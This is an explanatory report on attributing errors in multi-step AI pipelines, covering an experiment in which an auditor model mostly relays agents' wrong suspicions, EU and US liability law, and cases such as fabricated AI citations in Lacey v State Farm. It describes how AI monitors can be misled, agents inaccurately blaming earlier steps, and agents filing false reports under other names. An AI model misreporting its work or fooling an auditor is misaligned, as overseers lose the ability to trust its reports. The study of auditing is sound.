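The findings about auditing are weaker evidence than a registered test would provide. Arslan planned to compare reports with documents only as a description, and then had to change the plan because the auditor was supposed to read the messages between steps and the finished system had none. The reports used instead contained the agents' suspicions, which turned out to matter a great deal, but the test that isolated those suspicions was exploratory.

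### An auditor that relays accusations

Another model, Qwen3-30B, acted as auditor and named the step where the defect entered. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When GPT agents ran the supply chain, the auditor was right in 26.0% of runs if it read their reports and 63.9% if it read the underlying documents. With Claude agents, the figures were almost equal, at 63.2% and 63.3%. In 95% of runs with either model, the auditor reading reports chose a step that some agent had suspected.

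So its success depended on whether an agent had suspected the right step. Arslan tested this by deleting only the line "Suspected origin: step *N*" from the reports.

| Agents' model | Did any agent suspect the true origin? | Full reports | Reports without suspicions | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
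| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

For GPT agents, deleting the line raised accuracy by 41.2 points where the suspicions were wrong and lowered it by 14.7 points where one was right. The 4.1% in the first row is far worse than guessing, and always naming step 5 would have scored 31.0% on the same runs. The GPT agents were bad at identifying the step at fault. When a document was missing, they blamed step 1 in 95% of cases, regardless of where the gap arose.

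The effect was almost the same when Arslan ran both versions again in random order, and similar with a second auditor. Some reports also named the true step or the responsible company in their free text. Excluding those runs left the gain for GPT agents unchanged and reduced the gain for Claude agents from 26.7 to 20.1 points. Wrong suspicions also misled stronger auditors. On runs by GPT agents, GPT-5 found the origin in 5.0% of cases with the line and 28.1% without it, while Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% with the line and 52.5% without it.

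Deletion helped least with early errors. For runs by GPT agents with wrong suspicions, deletion raised accuracy from 0.8% to 73.5% when the defect entered at step 5, but only from 12.5% to 21.9% at step 1. An office looking for a misread scan at the start of its pipeline should therefore expect a much smaller gain than average.

Arslan also gave the auditor clean runs and told it there might be no defect. It accused nobody in the 7,996 clean runs where no agent had raised an alarm. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor accused an innocent party in 34.4% of the runs by GPT agents and 62.6% of those by Claude agents. Arslan concludes that the auditor mostly relays accusations and does little checking.

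The silent runs are weaker evidence for that conclusion than the false alarms, because accusing nobody is the right answer when nothing is wrong. A better test would measure how often the auditor finds a real defect that every agent missed, but Arslan's figures for defective runs combine runs where no agent raised an alarm with runs where one did. This matters because some agents rarely raise alarms. Three of seven cheaper models that Arslan tried out for the supply chain raised none in 300 attempts, so an auditor that only relays alarms would find nothing in their reports.

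The wording of the auditor's instructions also affected its findings. An earlier version stated that someone had introduced a defect, and the auditor agreed in 62.3% and 83.3% of the silent clean runs. Arslan discarded those results because they measured compliance with a false statement. Investigators who start from a complaint can easily make the same mistake of telling the auditor that a defect exists, so the office should tell its auditor that there may be no fault.

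When six companies took part, GPT agents identified the true origin of a defect in 37.2% of cases if it lay with another company but in only 6.1% if it lay with their own. This gap is not evidence that the agents were protecting their own companies, because accuracy depended on position in the pipeline in much the same way when one company ran all six steps. An agent at the step where a defect enters sees it among the incoming material and tends to blame an earlier step.

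### When deleting the suspicion pays

Deleting the line helps in some runs and hurts in others, so Arslan gives a formula for the net effect. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the agents' suspicions are wrong, *g* the accuracy that deletion gains in those runs, and *c* the accuracy it costs in the rest. The net change in accuracy is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive if *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). For GPT agents, that is 14.7/(41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%. For Claude agents, it is 9.0/(26.7 + 9.0), or about 25%.

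The suspicions were wrong in 59.5% of the runs by GPT agents and 27.2% of those by Claude agents. The formula therefore predicts gains of 18.6 points for GPT agents and 0.7 for Claude agents, whereas Arslan reports overall gains of 9.5 and 0.3. Both gains are positive, as predicted, but the one for GPT agents is only about half the predicted size. The overall figures seem to cover a different set of runs, which may include some where no agent suspected anything and so there was no line to delete.

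The break-even point changes with the setting. Arslan repeated the test on a simulated software pipeline in which six vendors built, tested and released a program. Where the suspicions were wrong, deletion raised accuracy by 47.7 points for GPT agents and 61.1 for Claude agents. Where they were right, deletion lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for GPT agents and raised it by 4.0 for Claude agents, though neither change was clearly different from zero. This puts the break-even point at about 3% for GPT agents, while for Claude agents deletion did not measurably reduce accuracy. The GPT estimate is imprecise. The 95% range for the drop in accuracy extends to 13.8 points, which would put the break-even point at about 22%.

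The threshold can be higher with a different auditor. In the supply chain, GPT-5 gained 23.1 points from deletion when the GPT agents were wrong and lost at least 17.5 when they were right, so deletion helps that auditor on balance only if suspicions are wrong in at least 43% of cases. The 26% figure therefore applies to one auditor reading reports from one simulated supply chain, and the benefits office shouldn't adopt it as a rule.

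### Designing reports for an audit

Arslan recommends keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an office can hide the conclusions from its auditor and still show them to anyone who finds them useful. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest logging both what an agent received and what it inferred. In the benefit case, "received an income of 24,000 with no warning" would go in one field and "suspected origin: step 3" in another.

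The office could then run the audit twice in separate sessions, with and without the suspicions, and have a person examine any cases where the results differ. It should not ask one model to answer and then reconsider after seeing the suspicions. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, answering first did not protect models from a wrong message.

Using a different model as auditor is not enough. Reid and colleagues recommend a mix of models because models of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes, but every auditor in Arslan's experiment was already a different model from the agents it audited.

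Access to the source documents helps more. With them, the auditor's accuracy was between 60% and 77% in all four rows of the table, and the full reports led to higher accuracy only when Claude agents had suspected the right step. An office that doesn't know how reliable its suppliers' suspicions are should ask for the documents first, such as the scan in the benefit case, which would be more useful than five reports about it.

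If the office can only get reports, it can measure their reliability in advance by planting known errors. Suppose it plants 100 and the agents' suspicions are wrong for 60. The true rate is then probably between 50% and 70%, well above Arslan's break-even point of 26%. If they are wrong for 27, the range is about 18% to 36%, which doesn't settle whether to use the suspicions, but the choice makes little difference when the rate is so close to break-even. The office should also audit the planted errors both with and without the suspicions, because how much they help or hurt depends on its own auditor. This measures the net effect directly, and the office can then use the formula to predict what will happen if a supplier changes its model and the error rate shifts.

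### Reports from companies with something to lose

No agent in the simulation could lose a contract or face a claim for damages. Arslan acknowledges that the study cannot distinguish motivation from skilled instruction-following, and draws no conclusions about how human organisations behave. Real companies would have a reason to design agents that blame others. The suspicions those agents report would probably be wrong more often, which strengthens the case for deleting such suspicions.

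But companies can also slant what they report as observations. Step 2's owner could truthfully write "summarised the file, income 24,000" and leave out that the figure came with a warning. Deleting suspicions from the reports would not restore the missing warning. Companies that knew their suspicions would be deleted could also move their accusations into the free text. Planted errors may not reveal either tactic, because suppliers have little to lose in a test.

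The simulation is also simpler than the benefit case because each faulty run has only one defect. It measures whether an auditor can find the defect's origin, but not whether they would notice both that one company dropped a warning and that another skipped a check. In a follow-up sample of 20 cases with planted defects, the one person who checked the material found it arguable in 10 whether the missing document mattered.

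### What the Australian framework proposes

Reid and colleagues wrote their framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The framework sorts systems by how much governance their agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may interact in an open environment with no common authority. The benefits office and its five suppliers would belong to the second group if they agreed on common rules.

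The framework divides attribution into finding the agent that caused an outcome and finding the person or organisation that authorised it. An investigator can find one without the other. For example, if several companies' agents act through a shared account, the log may show which action did the damage but not who is responsible for it.

It can be impossible to identify the responsible agent because the record is incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to pick out of a complete record, or because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping can solve the first two problems, and that in the third case only the whole set of agents can be held responsible. They are too optimistic about the second problem, since the model in the TraceElephant test usually chose the wrong step even with the complete record.

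For organisations under common rules, the framework proposes three optional controls: a shared identity system that links each agent to an organisation anyone can verify, a shared log that reveals tampering, and records that each participant signs for its own agents. It notes that a signature proves only that the participant vouched for the record, not that the action happened. The office could then hold a supplier to its report, but a signed report that blames the wrong step would mislead an auditor as much as an unsigned one. The framework draws on published research and talks with industry, and the controls were not tested together.

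When agents have no common authority, nobody can issue identities that every participant must use, so even signatures may be of little use. An agent can file a false report and come back under another name, or file several reports under different names. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, so five matching reports there could all come from one owner.

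## How law and contracts divide liability along the chain

If five companies blame each other for a misread income, a court can order them to hand over documents they would not share voluntarily, and it can make one of them pay for a loss that several helped to cause. Judges had to decide when a later mistake excuses an earlier one, and when people may rely on someone else's work, long before anyone automated a decision.

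### When a later mistake relieves the first

Lawyers ask whether a later event broke the chain of causation between the first mistake and the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré looked for the principles behind the answers that courts and ordinary people give. They argued that an extraordinary coincidence usually relieves the first person of responsibility, as does another person's free, informed and deliberate act that exploits the situation. For example, someone who drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken has burned down the forest if a breeze spreads the flames, but if the flames are dying when a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned it down.

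Carelessness later in the pipeline usually does not break the chain of causation. A clerk who skips the comparison with the scan has not chosen to refuse an eligible applicant, so the misreading remains a cause of the refusal. The clerk would break the chain by confirming the refusal out of spite, knowing that the applicant earned 2,400. Most carriers pass on errors unknowingly, so this test rarely frees the owner of the origin step from liability.

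In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Atkin held in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest civil court, that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the final consumer if there is "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Manufacturers began to argue that somebody could have examined the goods, but later courts mostly accepted this only where the manufacturer had good reason to expect an inspection that would reveal the defect. If someone along the chain actually knows of the defect, that counts for more than a chance to inspect. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), an employer knew that a badly hardened chisel had already splintered but left it in use. When it injured a second worker, the court held the employer responsible, not the manufacturer.

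The provider of the scan reader could similarly argue that its reader sent "24,000, low confidence" and the owner of step 2 carried on despite the warning. A provider whose reader sends every figure without a confidence mark could not make this argument, even if the office employs many clerks to check the figures.

### Relying on someone else's work

A warning also matters in English law on careless statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after a bank wrongly vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords decided that someone who makes a careless statement can owe damages to a person who reasonably relied on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". A low-confidence mark does not expressly disclaim liability, but it makes it harder for a later owner to argue that relying on the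 figure was reasonable.

American securities law has more detailed rules on when one party may rely on another's work. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an underwriter who helps sell shares can be liable for false statements in the company's registration document. To escape liability for most parts of the document, the underwriter has to show that it investigated them reasonably. For accounts certified by an auditor, it needs only to show that it had no reasonable ground to believe them untrue. The underwriters of WorldCom, a telephone company that had hidden billions in costs, used this defence, but a federal judge ruled in 2004 that warning signs can defeat it. WorldCom had reported much lower costs relative to revenue than its competitors, and a jury would have had to decide whether that should have made the underwriters ask questions.

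The underwriters' position is close to that of step 4 in the benefit case, where only the size of the figure was suspicious. But the clerk's position is worse, because the clerk had instructions to compare the figure with the scan even if nothing looked odd.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on incorrect information from the airline's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but it linked to a page stating that he could not. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of its website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

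The decision supports an applicant who trusts an official letter and doesn't check it for errors. It has little weight as a precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt also claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal did not have to divide the loss between the airline and whoever built the chatbot.

### Repeating a falsehood

Defamation law is the strictest about carriers. Under the English repetition rule, a newspaper that prints "A says that B takes bribes" has to prove that B takes bribes, not just that A said so. A can also be liable for the further damage if the repetition was foreseeable.

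This rule goes further than the moral view that someone who merely reports a claim has not vouched for it. A false accusation can damage a reputation just as much when it names a source, and without the rule anyone could spread one without liability by naming the person who started it.

The rule has exceptions for people who could hardly have checked. A bookseller can usually avoid liability for a libel in a book if they had no reason to suspect it. Some American states protect newspapers that reprint a story from a reputable news agency, if nothing in the story should have made them doubt it.

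Few pipeline errors will lead to a defamation claim. A letter sent only to the applicant doesn't spread the error to anyone else, and a high income alone doesn't harm anyone's reputation. That would change if the office told the police or a credit agency that the applicant had hidden 24,000 a month. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has a milder rule that covers more cases. An organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it gave the wrong version to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

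### When an earlier output counts as the decision

The owner of an early step may argue that it only supplied information and that someone else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender refused credit to a consumer on the basis of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the procedure and erase data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The National Law Review reports that SCHUFA argued any such effect came from the independent decision of whoever used the score.

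In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that argument. It treated the calculation of the score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that people would lose protection whenever three parties were involved if only the lender's act counted as a decision, and that a low score led the lender to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

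The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score. A lender that rejects 95% of low scorers probably draws strongly on it, but it is unclear whether one that rejects 60% does. The court also did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to Michalsons, a South African law firm, it sent the case back to Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

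In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what a credit agency must explain to the people it assesses. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment found that she might not pay. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the procedure had used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over an algorithm would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

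An explanation of this kind would let the benefit applicant find the error at once. It could be as short as "We recorded your monthly income as 24,000. At 3,000 or less we would not have refused," which reveals no secret.

An American court reached a similar point through employment law. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through the software company Workday's platform, and alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. In May 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Neither ruling found that the tools discriminate. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*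 (November 2026) still cites the case for that agency theory.

Dickinson Wright also notes that a computer program cannot be an agent in this legal sense. Under a leading restatement of American agency law, it is an instrument of the person who uses it. So an employer cannot blame the software as it might blame a disobedient employee, but the company that runs the software may share the employer's liability.

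### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 product liability rules and lists software among the products it covers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 set that date, and some law firms still write "after 9 December". A scan reader sold in 2025 stays under the old rules, which did not mention software.

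The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), read with the recitals that explain the aims of each article, counts cloud software as a product and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not count information as a product. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper column was not a defective product even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider might argue by analogy that "24,000" is only information. The better reply is that the false figure came from the way the program ran, which, according to the recitals, is a way software can cause damage.

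Several parts of the European Union directive bear directly on chains of steps:

- Manufacturers of a finished product are liable for defective components that they integrated or allowed others to integrate. The component's manufacturer is liable too, unless the defect is due to the finished product's design or the instructions its manufacturer gave.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any one of them. Lawyers call this joint and several liability.
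- A company's liability to the injured person does not shrink because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. It can shrink if the injured person was at fault.
- A company that has paid can seek recourse from the others, under national law.

Under the third rule, the origin of an error remains liable even if someone else repeats it. Under *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the maker of a scan reader could argue in its defence that it had reason to expect a later check. Under the directive, the maker cannot use the clerk's failure to reduce what it owes an injured person, although it can raise that failure later when the companies divide the bill. The defective product must still have caused the damage, so the rule doesn't settle what happens if a court finds that a later act broke the chain of causation entirely.

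The directive also does not favour those who pass on someone else's error. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts in deciding whether it is defective. A program sold as a safety check could therefore be defective because it let another system's error through.

The directive also helps people who cannot inspect a pipeline. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Defendants can rebut all these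 presumptions, but a good audit trail may be the only way to do so.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, but these can withhold trade secrets, and their failure to disclose creates no presumption of a defect. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain in late October as still at an early stage. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive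 directly against a private company and has to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October about treating software and AI systems as products. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the commission's final report is expected in late 2027.

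### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties but gives injured people no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs claims based on fault.

For high-risk systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the provider to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also give deployers instructions that describe the system's limits. A deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, ensure that the input data it controls are relevant, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. An office that gave a clerk a few seconds for each case and no way to send one back would struggle to show that it had met the oversight duty.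 Providers and deployers also have logging duties. The EU postponed these rules, among others, to December 2027.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a new, high-risk purpose. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs. That agreement would be the natural place to require that a confidence score be passed on at each handoff.

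The Act is awkward to apply to a pipeline because it regulates systems, and a pipeline could count as one system or several. It classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, but exempts those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Turning a scan into a number looks like a procedural task, and summarising a file might be a preparatory one. Step 3 applies a rule written entirely by people, so it may not be AI. A regulator that judged each step separately might therefore find no high-risk system in a pipeline that refuses benefits. Treating the steps as one system would make the pipeline high-risk, and seems more faithful to the Act's purpose. The office that commissioned the pipeline and put it into service under its own name might then be both provider and deployer.

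### Bills in the United States

No US federal statute deals specifically with liability for AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright. The best-known proposal is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright still described it as a bill on 9 November.

The bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack. Current federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

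Each party would therefore be responsible for its own failing and could not use the other's as an excuse. The bill would not help the benefit applicant, because the error came from a misread scan, not from hacking.

Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, comes closer. Introduced by Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin, it would classify AI systems as products and allow liability claims if they cause harm (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and the bill would restrict unconscionable waivers of liability. A third bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), is mainly about verifying agents and their permissions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes about liability under it when an agent follows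 an ambiguous instruction. For example, someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a far more expensive booking than they expected.

### What a contract can shift

Providers already use contracts to limit their liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake.

Such a term binds only the companies that agreed to it, so it cannot take away the claims of the benefit applicant, who never signed the provider's contract. The European Union directive expressly bars contracts from limiting or excluding a company's liability to the injured person. But the term can determine who bears the cost afterwards. An office that has compensated the applicant may have agreed not to recover anything from the provider, even if the misreading was the main cause.

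Courts can refuse to enforce some of these terms. German courts, for instance, can strike down unreasonable standard terms even between businesses. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product to waive its right to seek recourse from that company if the software proves defective. It has no such provision for larger suppliers, so the effect of waivers in their favor depends on national law.

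A contract can also bind a company to its agents' mistakes. Under a uniform law that nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract that no human has reviewed. If one agent invents an inventory figure and later agents order far too much, as in Lichtenberg's hypothetical case, the buyer will probably have to pay the supplier.

Buyers with enough bargaining power can negotiate contracts that cover more than who pays. Matheson advises life sciences manufacturers to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act. It also advises them to secure contractual access to the information needed to investigate a problem. The benefits office could follow the same advice and add a term that forbids suppliers from removing any warning they receive.

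### Five companies and one refusal

Suppose the benefits office has hired a different company for each step. One supplies the scan reader, another supplies the summarising software, a third applies the office's income rule, a fourth employs the clerks who confirm refusals, and a fifth sends the letters. All five companies are in the EU, and all their software reached the market after 8 December 2026.

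The applicant's easiest remedy is to appeal to the office with proof that they earn 2,400, and national benefits law will normally require the office to reconsider. They can also demand under the GDPR that the office correct the figure. Neither step requires finding where the error began. If the office pays the benefit with arrears, the applicant may have little left to sue for.

If the delay has cost the applicant money, say in bank charges or unpaid rent, they can seek damages under Article 82 of the GDPR. Arpali (2026) explains in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages* that an infringement does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, and that proving how it led to the damage is difficult when the organisation holds the evidence. The applicant would have to show that the office broke a duty, such as the duty to take reasonable steps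 to keep personal data accurate, and that this caused the loss. The office could then avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event.

The five companies probably count as processors, which handle data on the office's behalf. A processor is liable if it breaks a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or departs from the office's lawful instructions. The reader company, where the error began, did what the office hired it to do, so it is probably not liable. The summary company's liability depends on whether the office told it to keep warnings. The clerks' employer is the most likely to be liable, because the office's instructions required a comparison with the scan and the clerk skipped it. If both the office and that employer are liable, each owes the applicant the whole loss, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

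The applicant could also argue that this was an automated decision, because a nine-second review without opening the scan is not real human involvement. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case fits the refusal at step 3, because the office drew strongly on that refusal. It fits the misreading at step 1 less well, since an income figure is an input to an assessment and not a prediction about the person. But SCHUFA scored people for its own business, whereas the company at step 3 applies the office's rule, so a court would probably treat the decision as the office's own.

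An applicant cannot recover the missing benefit through product liability. The recitals to the European Union directive exclude pure economic loss, which is a loss of money without injury or damage to property or data. If the refusal causes medically recognised depression, that counts as personal injury, and the applicant could claim for therapy and for earnings lost through the illness. They still could not claim for the benefit itself, because the illness did not cause that loss.

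| Party | Claim for the illness under the directive | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reader company | Possible, since its software misread the scan | The reader marked the figure as doubtful, as designed |
| Summary company | Stronger, since its software removed a warning | The office's design or instructions caused the omission |
| Rule company | Weak | The program applied the right rule |
| Clerks' employer | None, since it supplies a service and not a product; a negligence claim may be possible | The workload made the check impossible |
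| Letter company | Very weak | The software sent the letter it received |
| Benefits office | Possible if it counts as the manufacturer of the whole pipeline | Running a benefits system is not a commercial activity |

The office's defence is uncertain because the recitals treat products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, which could cover a pipeline that an office assembled for itself. All these claims also require a defective product, meaning one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A court may doubt that anyone expects a summary of an income form to protect their health. The presumption of a causal link helps claimants only if the damage is typical of the defect, and depression may not be.

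If a court accepts the claim and puts the damage at 10,000, the applicant can collect all of it from the summary company, even though the clerks skipped a check. Suppose national law assigns 60% of the responsibility to the summary company and 40% to the clerks' employer. The summary company can then try to recover 4,000 from the employer. Because the directive's right of recourse covers only companies liable under the directive, and the employer isn't, the summary company has to use national rules on contribution between wrongdoers. It must prove that the employer had a duty to check, skipped the check and would otherwise have caught the error. If the employer has gone bankrupt, the summary company bears the 4,000 instead of the applicant.

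If the summary company's terms made the office "solely responsible" for mistakes, the company could also try to pass its share of the bill to the office. A national court would then have to decide whether that term covers damage from the company's own defective software.

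## Three failures traced from origin to harm

The benefit refusal is an invented case, so the origin of its error is known from the start. Investigators of a real failure start from the harm and work backwards through whatever records people kept. Three failures left enough records to trace this way: a court brief with false citations, an armed police response to a cancelled alarm, and an Australian scheme that used an unlawful method to claim welfare debts.

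### A brief with false citations

In *Lacey v State Farm*, Jacquelyn Lacey accused the insurer State Farm of denying or delaying cover in bad faith. The two sides disagreed about which of State Farm's internal notes were legally privileged, meaning that the company could keep them from her. A federal court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle the dispute, and he asked both sides for a short brief. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published Wilner's order on what followed, along with sworn statements by three of the lawyers. Together they give this sequence:

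1. On 9 April 2025, Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, emailed an outline of the brief to K&L Gates. He was preparing for a trial and had made the outline partly with three AI tools: CoCounsel, Westlaw's research tool and Google's Gemini. He did not mention this.
2. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft. He verified the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed that someone there had already checked them.
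3. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, commented on the draft without checking individual citations. He presumed that a check would happen before filing.
4. Copeland approved the revised draft, and his firm filed it on 14 April. He assumed that someone had checked the citations.
5. Wilner could not find one of the cases, or a long quotation from another, and emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later, he received a new version without those two errors but with about six others.

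Around nine of the 27 citations in the first version were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

The errors can be traced back to Copeland's outline but no further. Wilner attributed them to the AI tools. Copeland was less certain, and said that either a tool had returned false information or he had miscopied its output. A saved copy of each tool's output would have settled this and shown which of the three tools, if any, produced the errors.

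Each firm then argued that the other should have caught the errors. K&L Gates said it deserved no sanction because it blocks lawyers without special training from using AI tools, had no reason to doubt a trusted partner firm, and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Ellis George replied that Copeland had described his outline as "not intended to be a guide" and had expected the people drafting the brief to check its citations. It also said that he had used tools designed for lawyers, but Gemini is not one.

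A pipeline makes it easy for people to excuse themselves from checking. The people in the middle trusted the source and left the last check to whoever filed the brief, while the person who filed it relied on them to check it. Unlike the customer in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, they were all professionals with a duty to verify what they passed on. Under a federal rule, a lawyer who presents a brief certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry.

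Wilner accepted neither excuse. He criticised Copeland for putting his colleagues "in harm's way" by not telling them where the outline came from, and K&L Gates for not checking it. In his view, perhaps the worst failure was sending the second version without mentioning AI. Trust in a colleague can explain the first brief but not the second, because by then Wilner had told the lawyers about two bad citations. Keech said he had thought the problem was limited to those two and had probably come from formatting trouble during filing, but formatting trouble can't produce a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

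The order attributes the second version to K&L Gates, but according to the sworn statements, Copeland chose the replacement citations and filed the brief. Vahedy confirmed the replacements and sent the email, which said that the two references had been "inadvertently included". If the statements are accurate, both firms contributed to the step that Wilner criticised most, which makes his decision to hold them responsible together easier to defend.

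His finding that they acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith" is more open to argument. It required recklessness plus something further, and he found an improper purpose in their attempt to influence his analysis of the privilege dispute. The evidence of an improper purpose is much weaker than the evidence of recklessness, because lawyers write every brief to influence the analysis of a dispute.

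The lawyers also argued that the false citations mostly supported correct statements of law. Wilner called this a weak defence. He had found the authorities persuasive and had almost cited them in his own order, where later readers would have had even less reason to doubt them.

After the failure, all three lawyers swore to lists of corrections. The lists are almost identical, and Copeland said he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. All three lists place one passage on page 477 of a decision, although Wilner had already told the lawyers that he had found it on page 483. The lists therefore cannot count as three independent checks.

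Wilner struck the briefs and refused the disclosure that Lacey had asked for. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's. The ABA Journal reports that the firms are jointly and severally liable for the whole sum. Wilner did not sanction any individual lawyer, because they had admitted their mistakes and apologised. He also did not say how much of the fault lay with each firm, which joint liability made unnecessary. Lacey pays none of the money, but she did not get the disclosure, even though Wilner thought she was clearly not at fault.

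### A cancelled gun alert

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was talking with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just finished a bag of Doritos. He told The Baltimore Banner that police pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the bag.

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for objects that look like guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), company staff review alerts that pass a set threshold and forward those that remain after review to school safety officials, who decide whether to involve the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times for that evening.

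| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

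The reviewers canceled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it. The detector made the original mistake, but three people corrected it within about two minutes. The principal confirmed both the cancellation and her report in a letter to parents that ABC 17 News quoted.

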